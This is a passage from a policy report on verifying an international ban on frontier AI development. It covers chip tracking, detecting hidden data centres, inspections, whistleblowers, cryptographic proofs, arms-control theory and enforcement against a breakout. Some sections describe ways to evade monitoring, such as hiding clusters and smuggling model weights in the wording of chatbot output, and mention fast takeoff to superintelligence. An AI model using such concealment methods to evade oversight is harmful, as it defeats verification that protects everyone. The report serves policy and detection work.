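The paper by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, covers only technical feasibility. It does not explain how the United States and China would each check that the other was tracking its own chips properly. China is building its own chip supply chain, so foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

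### Finding the chips that already exist

Monitoring factories does not cover the chips that buyers already own. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

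A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. Epoch has identified data centres housing only about 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for the largest sites. Under a treaty, inspectors could ask each known owner to show them the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of a cluster a state could hide. The estimate assumes that the production figures are right, that investigators trace most of the missing chips, and that known owners present their chips when asked. If a government helped a company misreport its stock, the true limit could be higher.

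A million is far too high for a single site, however. That many H100-class chips would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and nobody could hide such a site from satellites. The figure is more plausible as a limit on what a state could hide across many sites. Some of the missing chips are probably in China, since Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

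Investigators can also look for the buildings that house the chips. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the site must remove. Operators of a site drawing about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, typically use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Big buildings commonly have such equipment, but 10,000 chips would fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers is unusual.

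The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of these signs with training times from the MIRI draft, which are based on the assumption that the chips are used very efficiently.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer might see | Time to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site with major power lines | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 28 hours |
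| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. That figure rests on a single test of image-recognition software by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The software found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well below 10. Intelligence agencies also have sources that Clymer did not.

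Electricity records are another clue, though they raise more false alarms. A data centre draws a high, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts at between 10,000 and 30,000. A screening method that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would send inspectors to between 100 and 300 innocent sites, not counting other kinds of building.

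None of these figures account for deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state trying to hide its chips could have secret sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They consider this range very uncertain.

The MIRI draft would require governments to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold more than 600 times smaller than the sites satellites reliably find. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on compulsory reporting, sales records and inspections to find these smaller clusters. The draft gives governments 120 days, but the expected time in its appendix is up to two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. Domestic police with legal powers might do this well if their government wanted them to, but a rival would worry that the government was steering them away from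 its own secret site.

Koopmanschap and Barten also examined how well each kind of control would work if violations required less compute. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would become more expensive but could still work. Finding hidden capacity would fail first, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are many more ordinary buildings to check.

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer following chips to searching for data centres, because developers can already train one model across several sites, as Google did with Gemini. Inspectors who looked only for buildings with 100,000 chips could overlook the same number spread across smaller buildings, but chip records would still show that 100,000 were missing.

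The longer governments delay a ban, the harder it becomes to find a secret programme. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but chips will spread if governments do nothing, and that spread might be impossible to reverse. States that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it starts. They might also refuse to let anyone count the chips in sensitive military data centres.

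AI chips typically last only a few years, so a secret programme would gradually lose its hidden chips under a ban if factory monitoring stopped it from replacing them. But better algorithms could more than make up for the lost chips.

### Checking declared chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish forbidden training from inference, the permitted running of existing models. With current methods, chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips doing inference. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections among themselves but only a slow one to the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry text to customers, but it would prevent the group from taking part efficiently in a large training run.

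Inspectors could also audit the work afterwards. The owner would declare the code, data and results of each job, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of the work on a computer that both sides trusted. If 5 per cent of the pieces were false, repeating 50 of them would give a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of exposing at least one. Power meters and other sensors would show whether the declared jobs accounted for all the work the chips had done. Researchers have not yet developed tests that would catch every fabricated record.

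If no other method gives enough assurance, inspectors can have the chips switched off and make sure they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this option makes the task solvable at any compute threshold. It is expensive, because the owners would lose the use of hardware worth billions of dollars.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each meant to be able to expose a violation by itself. In the first, security features built into the chips would keep a signed record of what the chips had computed. Two more would use separate devices, one to sample the data passing between chips and the other to measure their power use. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

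The technical layers of verification are not ready. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official security rating, and makers of AI chips have less experience than Intel in resisting attacks. If existing chips proved insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers could fit external devices to existing chips instead, but they might need one per chip and the readings would be less precise.

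Scher and Thiergart would use physical access to make up for immature technology. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and return to check that nothing had moved. Governments could start this soon if they were willing to admit foreign inspectors, whereas in November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, treat inspections and satellite images only as supplements, because they think a determined state could evade them. Inspections seem the better place to start, since a treaty cannot rely on devices that do not exist yet.

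The six layers may also give less protection than six independent ones would. If each independent layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 98 per cent. But the three human layers depend largely on the same employees, so a loyal workforce could defeat all of them. The technical layers mostly work on chips that somebody has already located, so they would offer little protection against a secret site full of older chips.

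Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident that others were complying, if engineers solve a long list of problems. They accept that a cheat would attack the weakest point of a verification system, so the whole system is only about as strong as that point. They also limit their claims to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, but a research ban would have to cover far smaller projects.

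### Looking for the research itself

Research often takes much less computing than the models it makes possible. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI used the original papers behind 36 advances in the openly available Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models to estimate the hardware and total number of operations each paper's experiments required. About half of the advances would have been possible with no more than 8 H100s, half the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

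An important AI idea can be developed with little hardware. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 1/250 of the level at which monitoring of training would begin under the MIRI draft. The draft would forbid such research today, but enforcing its rules on chips would not reveal the work.

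Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, so these advances took more computing power than the figures show. But researchers who were short of chips would probably have used them more carefully and needed less. The sample also excludes unpublished methods from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as advances in post-training.

Experiments are getting bigger. The number of operations used per advance grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold. If those trends continued, the typical advance in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. Such a cluster would draw roughly a megawatt, which is still too little for satellites to detect reliably.

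Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check a research ban under these conditions. Aaron Scher, one of the lead authors of the MIRI draft, has three kinds of violator in mind:

- secret state projects, with excellent security and possibly hidden data centres
- established AI companies, which have the skills but generally obey the law
- academics and others with few resources, who might act from conviction and would make slow progress unless they found a new approach

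Governments know which companies do AI research and can send auditors to them, but inspectors may not know that a secret state project exists.

A promising result on eight chips may not hold for a frontier model. Engineers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances have different effects at different scales. A covert team that wanted to overtake the existing frontier would therefore need a larger cluster at some point, which would give inspectors another chance to find it. How often research stalls for lack of compute is still disputed.

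One of Scher's proposals takes advantage of this need for scale. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody had used before the ban. A covert team could develop a method on hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it then used that method in a large declared data centre. The check would miss a state with enough hidden chips to do both.

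A secret programme would also be easier to find if it employed many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out many builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. A secret project could be smaller, especially if it only had to improve on published work, but it would still need some people with rare skills.

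Making the research a crime would drive most people out of it. Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, twenty years of illicit work at 10 per cent would achieve as much as two years of research before the ban, enough to cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a ninth. At 1 per cent, twenty years would achieve about as much as ten weeks did before. The ban might slow progress less than this, because the people who carried on could include some of the best researchers, funded by a government.

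Scher lists 28 ways to enforce or check a research ban. Eight are aimed at covert projects and include whistleblowing, intelligence work and international search warrants. Twelve apply to declared organisations, such as former frontier companies. These organisations might have AI software review all their code, submit research plans for approval or accept full-time auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Five would check how monitored chips are used, for instance by screening what people ask AI models to do. The other three aim to stop people from creating or spreading models that can do AI research, and from spreading the algorithms and data behind them.

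Many of these ideas need years of development, and some could do harm. Scher warns that a government could also use surveillance of researchers to suppress dissent or legitimate science.

### What people might reveal

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. A whistleblower scheme gives employees a safe way to report violations and a reason to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant in a secret military project would risk more than their career, so Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

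Interviews can expose people who did not intend to reveal anything. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Under an AI treaty, inspectors might ask several employees about the same project and compare their answers. Contradictions would give them a reason to look further but would rarely be proof. Lie detectors would not provide proof either, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

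Intelligence agencies can work without the suspect's consent. They intercept messages, recruit informants and track purchases. They could notice if a state was hiring AI specialists or renting chips for no obvious purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. But secret evidence is hard for outsiders to check.

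Inspections are most useful once someone has a suspicion. An inspector inside a building can see at once that it is a data centre, whereas a satellite analyst may see only a warehouse with a lot of air conditioning. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

Experts disagree about how far to rely on whistleblowers. The MIRI draft's appendix rates them as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size down to 16 chips. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. This caution seems justified, because no senior scientist exposed Biopreparat until 1989. A secret of that size would be harder to keep in a country with a free press and independent courts.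 The United States might therefore find it harder than China to cheat, and would have more reason to doubt that a lack of whistleblowers in China meant compliance.

### Falling costs and automated research

All these estimates will change as AI takes less computing to build. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares two models of similar ability. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1-405B, while DeepSeek reported using only 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3, on slightly worse chips. With 1,000 chips, the first would take three and a half years and the second less than four months. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but the direction of the trend is not in dispute. DeepSeek's actual pace also suggests that training would take about three times as long as the MIRI draft estimates.

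Scher and Thiergart report that AI chips also improve, doing about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, on top of the roughly threefold annual gain from algorithms. If both trends continued, a forbidden model that at first needed a 100-megawatt site would need only 10 megawatts after about a year and a half, and satellites might miss a site that small. A research ban would slow these trends only to the extent that people obeyed it.

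Baker and colleagues conclude that no verification system could permanently prevent people from reaching a given level of AI. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI and allow time to develop defences against each new ability. The much longer halt that MIRI wants would therefore depend on the restrictions it proposes on research.

AI systems that do research themselves could make a secret programme much harder to find. A covert project now needs both chips and human experts, but Scher argues that it would need only chips once models can do most of the research. A state could run as many copies of its automated researchers as its hardware allowed, and few employees would be left to defect or give inconsistent answers in an interview.

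This change has already begun. When Scher and colleagues wrote the MIRI draft in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance research towards superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect, though humans still played an important part at that point. A month later, the attack on the HAWK signature scheme needed only one researcher and one model. That was a problem in cryptography, not AI development, but a covert AI project with so few people would have very few potential whistleblowers.

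Even a ban that froze AI at its present level would leave existing models in use. Inspectors would have to monitor what those models were doing as well as stop new training, and inference needs fewer chips than training. Software on declared chips could screen requests and flag any that looked like forbidden research, but it could not screen requests on a hidden cluster. If someone had copied a capable model there before the treaty began, the research could continue without a declared data centre.

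Automation would help inspectors too. AI systems could read every line of code at a monitored company and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets better than a human auditor could. Monitoring AI systems that do research also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers. Baker and colleagues note that people would probably still build the data centres and direct the work, so some potential witnesses would remain. These gains mostly concern declared organisations, and automation seems likely to help cheats more than inspectors when a project is secret.

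Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design verification now for a world that already has superintelligent systems. Such systems might find new ways to make advanced chips, which would bypass the factories that inspectors were watching.

### How much could a state know about its rival?

Suppose two great powers accepted full inspections and a ban began soon, while AI research still needed human experts. The evidence would then support roughly the confidence levels below. These are judgements, because nobody has tested any of these methods against a state trying to hide an AI programme.

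| What a state would want to know about its rival | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Its declared data centres are not training forbidden models | High | Some chips might have to stay off |
| It has no secret factory for frontier chips | High | Someone might invent a simpler way to make them |
| It has no hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents | Fairly high | Deliberate concealment |
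| It has no hidden site with 10,000 | Moderate | Very little research on concealed sites |
| It has no hidden site with 1,000 | Low | Such a site looks like many ordinary buildings |
| Nobody is doing forbidden research on 16 chips or fewer | Very low | Almost no physical trace |

Without inspections, a state could still use satellites and spies to be fairly sure how many very large data centres its rival had, but not what they were computing. Even with inspections, it would struggle to judge how good its rival's unpublished ideas were unless an insider told it.

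A treaty can deter cheating even if detection is not certain. In the earlier example with a prize of 5, a one-in-three chance of discovery before the project succeeded was enough. For a five-year programme, that is about 8 per cent a year. If automated research cut the programme to six months, the same one-in-three chance would require a discovery rate equivalent to 56 per cent a year.

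## Why might governments refuse the inspections a ban needs?

A government that intended to obey a research ban might still refuse the inspections that could prove its compliance, because inspectors who look closely enough to find a secret training run will also see things that would help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general.

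The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rival states fail to agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, since arms races are expensive and both sides should gain. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. But a state can dispel that fear by allowing inspections, so it must have some reason to refuse them.

### A floor and a ceiling on access

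In their model, one state might build a new weapon while another watches it. In each round, the watcher either offers to settle their disputes or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or building weapons of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to start building in secret. Building costs k and has a probability λ of succeeding in that round. Under a deal, the watcher makes more generous offers as long as it sees no weapon being built.

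The deal must first make cheating unattractive. Leaving out a discount for delay, this requires

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

τ is the chance that the watcher detects a building effort before it succeeds. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the finished weapon than if it were caught and punished. If λ is 10 per cent, k is 2 and S is 20, the watcher needs at least a one-in-three chance of detection when G is 100, and at least 89 per cent when G is 200.

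The other condition limits how much inspectors may learn. A visit can show the watcher where to strike or what the host's forces lack. If the watcher learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or out-arming the host than by keeping the deal, the host cannot rely on it to comply. Suppose the host can safely accept inspections only if their chance of catching it cheating is at most 60 per cent. A deal is then possible when G is 100 but not when it is 200. A bigger prize can also lower this limit, because the host has more to gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

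Without that ceiling, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting the weapon. Under perfect inspection, the watcher would learn at once if the other side began building the weapon and could respond as it would without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

This result assumes that enough access could make detection certain. That is plausible for battleships but much less so for AI research on a few chips, which leaves almost no physical trace. Even a host with no other secrets might be unable to prove that it wasn't doing such research.

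### Palaces, cupboards and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors because inspections threatened his own security. They reject the common view that he wanted to keep Iran guessing, citing Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it and plenty against. Saddam lived in the palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded his life. Inspectors needed access to both while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to Saddam's security, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

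In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspectors because battleships took years to build and spies could easily spot them. Talks on armies and aircraft, which would have needed inspectors, failed.

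The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to realise that they could not accept such visits to their own factories either. They later proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of others made there. They knew this would let the Soviets hide some violations. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

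The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but secrecy did not necessarily cause all of them. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can always say it would expose secrets, as the Soviet generals apparently did. The cases are stronger evidence that secrecy affects which limits states accept than that it is the main reason they accept so few.

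### Where AI falls

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two measures. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how deeply the technology is built into military and economic life, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

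| | Few uses | Built into much of military and economic life |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles | Warships and combat aircraft: limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are also used widely across the military. The only agreement they found covering such a technology was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Nuclear power plants are also hard to tell from parts of a weapons programme, but they are separate from most other military activity. West German officials discussing nuclear inspections in 1967 worried about industrial espionage and did not mention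 wider military secrets.

Satellites became harder to cover with an arms treaty as they became more useful. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, because American intelligence thought it could recognise such weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Armies and businesses had also come to depend on satellites, so the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much.

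AI does badly on both measures. Armed forces use copies of commercial models, and changing a model's instructions can switch it from office work to target selection. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so it spreads into many jobs whose secrets an inspector might uncover. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

That is a prediction, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies, and it mainly concerns limits on military AI. A research ban would cover military and civilian research alike, so an inspector would need to know only whether someone was making a model more capable, not what the model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option in a footnote. The interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell civilian ones from military ones, but they would have lost the vehicles' economic value. A research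 ban would likewise sacrifice economic value to avoid that distinction, and data centres would still be full of secrets.

Some researchers are more hopeful about verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements. According to its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, several resemble past agreements on sensitive or dual-use resources and are roughly as easy to verify. The Initiative adds that a verification scheme suitable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets.

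### An inspector in a shared data centre

Suppose a company runs 20,000 H100 chips in one building. It uses most of them to answer questions from the public, but 4,000 are in a locked room and help an intelligence agency sort intercepted messages. An inspector cannot skip that room because, by the MIRI draft's figures, 4,000 chips could reach the draft's ceiling for training in about three days.

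The inspector has to establish that the company declared every chip, that the chips did the work the company reported, that none of this work broke the rules, and that no computing time is unaccounted for. Each kind of evidence could also reveal other information.

| Evidence the inspector might want | What it could give away |
|---|---|
| Chip counts and a plan of the building | Total capacity, and where to aim a missile or a sabotage team |
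| Program code | Secret algorithms, and the purpose of the classified work |
| Model weights | A complete working copy of the model |
| Questions and answers | Customers' data, and whose messages the agency can read |
| Detailed power and network readings | When the agency is busy, perhaps before an operation |

Governments might refuse inspections because an inspector could steal a copy of a model's weights that works as well as the original, whereas a missile inspector cannot leave with a warhead. Leaked algorithms would also spread the knowledge that a ban is supposed to contain.

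The company could move the agency's chips to another building. The commercial site would then be much easier to open to inspectors, but they would still have to inspect the new building, where almost everything would be secret.

### Can an inspector check without seeing?

Engineers are looking for ways to show an inspector only whether the owner broke the rules. Power meters outside the chips reveal little about the owner's work, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that their readings could reliably identify forbidden training if a state were trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would make the readings easier to interpret, but would expose what the owner wanted to protect.

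*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious device, which would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would turn all traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that do not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone altered it. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data. The inspector would later choose records at random, and the owner would have to supply the originals to a secure facility for checking. If the owner had falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

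The device would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, though it would not directly stop the work. A cheat could still hide data in the wording of ordinary chatbot answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making AI output exactly repeatable would prevent much of this leakage, and DeepSeek has released software that does so for a frontier model. The device so far exists only as a design and a slow software simulation, but its inventors think a few engineers could build a demonstration version within months.

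Re-running samples of declared work would provide stronger evidence, and developers can already reproduce many results exactly with identical hardware and settings. But both sides would have to trust the computer used for the check. The owner would worry that it might copy the weights, and the inspector would worry that the owner had rigged it to approve false records. In the shared data centre, the agency would have to hand over some of its intercepted messages. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building them among the remaining tasks.

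Cryptography could let governments avoid handing over the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation followed agreed rules without revealing its private inputs. Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a model with 13 billion parameters has processed about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) takes close to 15 minutes. It also lists a commercial system, Attestable, that proves a 31-billion-parameter model's output at 53 tokens a second on one H100 chip, so proofs for running models may soon be practical.

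Proofs of training are much further off. Proving one step of fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a 12-day training run would occupy the same chips for about 33 years. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by proving how a finished model scores on a test. The owner commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the measured parts of the proof took 131 seconds. This could show that a declared model scored no higher than the treaty allowed, but not how much compute went into it or whether the owner had a better one elsewhere.

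### Who builds the equipment?

Whoever supplies a monitoring device could tamper with it. The owner's country could build a meter that failed to record forbidden training, and the inspector's country could build one that secretly transmitted the data it collected. Even if they designed the device together, each side would still have to check that the factory had followed the design. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed ways to check chips from design to manufacture and found that no single one gave enough protection. A saboteur might add hidden circuits to a bought-in design or swap the silicon inside the package, and Cankaya and colleagues point out that software updates could not repair such damage.

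One proposed device is meant to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. Each side would use its own electronics, and simple glass splitters would copy the light in the cables so that each could check what the other's equipment sent. The owner could then confirm that only hashes reached the inspector. Both sides would still need guards and searches to make sure data had no other way out of the building.

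Work on shared hardware is at an early stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to publish its first design profile in late 2026, with working prototypes to follow. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years. In June 2026, Scher still counted checks on chip use among the methods that needed significant research.

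A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would solve the problem in principle, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a state might doubt its impartiality or fear that a rival's spies had joined it, as happened in Iraq. Automated code review raises a similar doubt, because each government would want proof that the software had checked all the code and that nobody had manipulated the result.

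For now, switching the chips off would expose the fewest secrets. A company might accept a shutdown if its government paid for the lost business, but an intelligence agency that relied on its chips every day probably would not.

None of this equipment helps with undeclared sites. To look for small hidden clusters, inspectors would need to enter military bases and ministries at short notice. Both superpowers rejected similar access in the 1980s. Scher suggests requiring a warrant from an international judge whom the host country had agreed to appoint. That might prevent searches that were only a pretext for spying, but it would not limit what inspectors saw once inside.

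## What could be done to a great power that broke the ban?

Discovering a violation helps the other parties only if they can still stop it or catch up. In a breakout, a state breaks or leaves a treaty and gains a lasting advantage before others can respond. Breakout time is how long this takes. Within that time, the others must notice the violation, agree on what it means, choose a response and make it work.

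### How long would a breakout take?

Breakout time depends heavily on the chips the violator already has. Because the MIRI draft leaves working chips in declared data centres, a government could expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run the same day. Its rivals would know about the violation at once, but the run would already have started.

Nobody knows how much computation a state would need to train a model that would give it a lasting advantage. If it needed 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft's ceiling, the training would take about four months on 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed, or 12 days on a million. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek actually achieved, it would take about a year on the smaller cluster and about five weeks on the larger one.

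The state might also need new training methods, and it would have to turn the model into weapons or economic strength. Both steps could go much faster if the model could do AI research itself. Hendrycks and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold is less confident that rivals would have time to react. His AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days.

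Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place could make breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft instead relies on strong verification and the will to enforce the rules.

Late discovery weakens deterrence even when inspectors are good at their job. Suppose a state has an 80 per cent chance of discovering a secret project, but only half of its discoveries would come early enough to act on. Its chance of discovering the project in time is then 40 per cent. In the earlier examples, that would deter a cheat whose prize was 5 but not one whose prize was 11, because deterring the latter required a 78 per cent chance.

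### Responses short of force

The mildest response is to publish the evidence. Exposure could drive away the violator's friends and embarrass its leaders, but it would not shut down any chips. It might also reveal how an intelligence agency got the information. Washington and London kept their protests about Biopreparat private, although they had a convincing witness. Exposure matters mainly because other countries will want to see evidence before they agree to anything harsher.

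Sanctions are the next step. The UN Security Council can order every member state to impose them, but the United States, China and Russia are permanent members, and each can veto such an order, even one against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement.

The precedents Scher and colleagues give involve much weaker countries. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in a deal that lifted most UN sanctions. The UN Security Council also sanctioned North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but North Korea kept building bombs. Governments can act without the Council. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries froze roughly $300 billion of its reserves, but Russia fought on for years. China's economy is much larger than Russia's, so broad sanctions on it would do much more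 damage to the countries imposing them. Sanctioning the United States would be harder still, because so much world trade relies on dollars and American banks.

Punishment can still make up for some weakness in detection. In the earlier model, a cheat caught in time got 2, because both sides then raced. If punishment takes away a further F, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating becomes

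d ≥ (T − 4)/(T − 2 + F).

For a prize of 11, a punishment of 5 lowers the required chance from 78 to 50 per cent. But if the violator thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that others will carry out the punishment, the expected punishment is 1 instead of 5, and the required chance is 70 per cent.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that countries publicly agree to punish any defector by more than it gains. This would need no new institutions. Countries would also be telling any future superintelligence how to treat a state that built it in breach of an agreement. The instruction would work only if the superintelligence cared what people had agreed, which supporters of a ban doubt.

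Cutting off chips would affect the three powers very differently. Russia has no frontier chip industry, so it would suffer most. China is building its own supply chain. The United States designs most of the leading chips but relies heavily on TSMC to make them, so Taiwan would have to cut off the country it looks to for protection. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That would hinder a long programme, but a state attempting a quick breakout would use the chips it already had.

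Scher and colleagues mention faster methods that their draft does not adopt. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. They could build chips that stopped working unless several countries kept renewing their licences, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. The switches would be much quicker than sanctions and much less dangerous than missiles. But they would not affect hidden chips, and each power would have to let its main rival disable computers that its own companies and armed forces relied on.

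The other parties could also resume their own research without anyone's permission, which would end the violator's hope of racing alone. But they would start late, and to restart quickly they would have to keep chips and skilled researchers on standby. That would shorten their own breakout time and make everyone more nervous. For supporters of the ban, resuming research would also bring back the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

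### Sabotage and armed attack

Sabotage would target the forbidden project itself. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built and that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. David Abecassis, a lead author of the MIRI draft, doubts that such attacks could halt AI development. He notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected.

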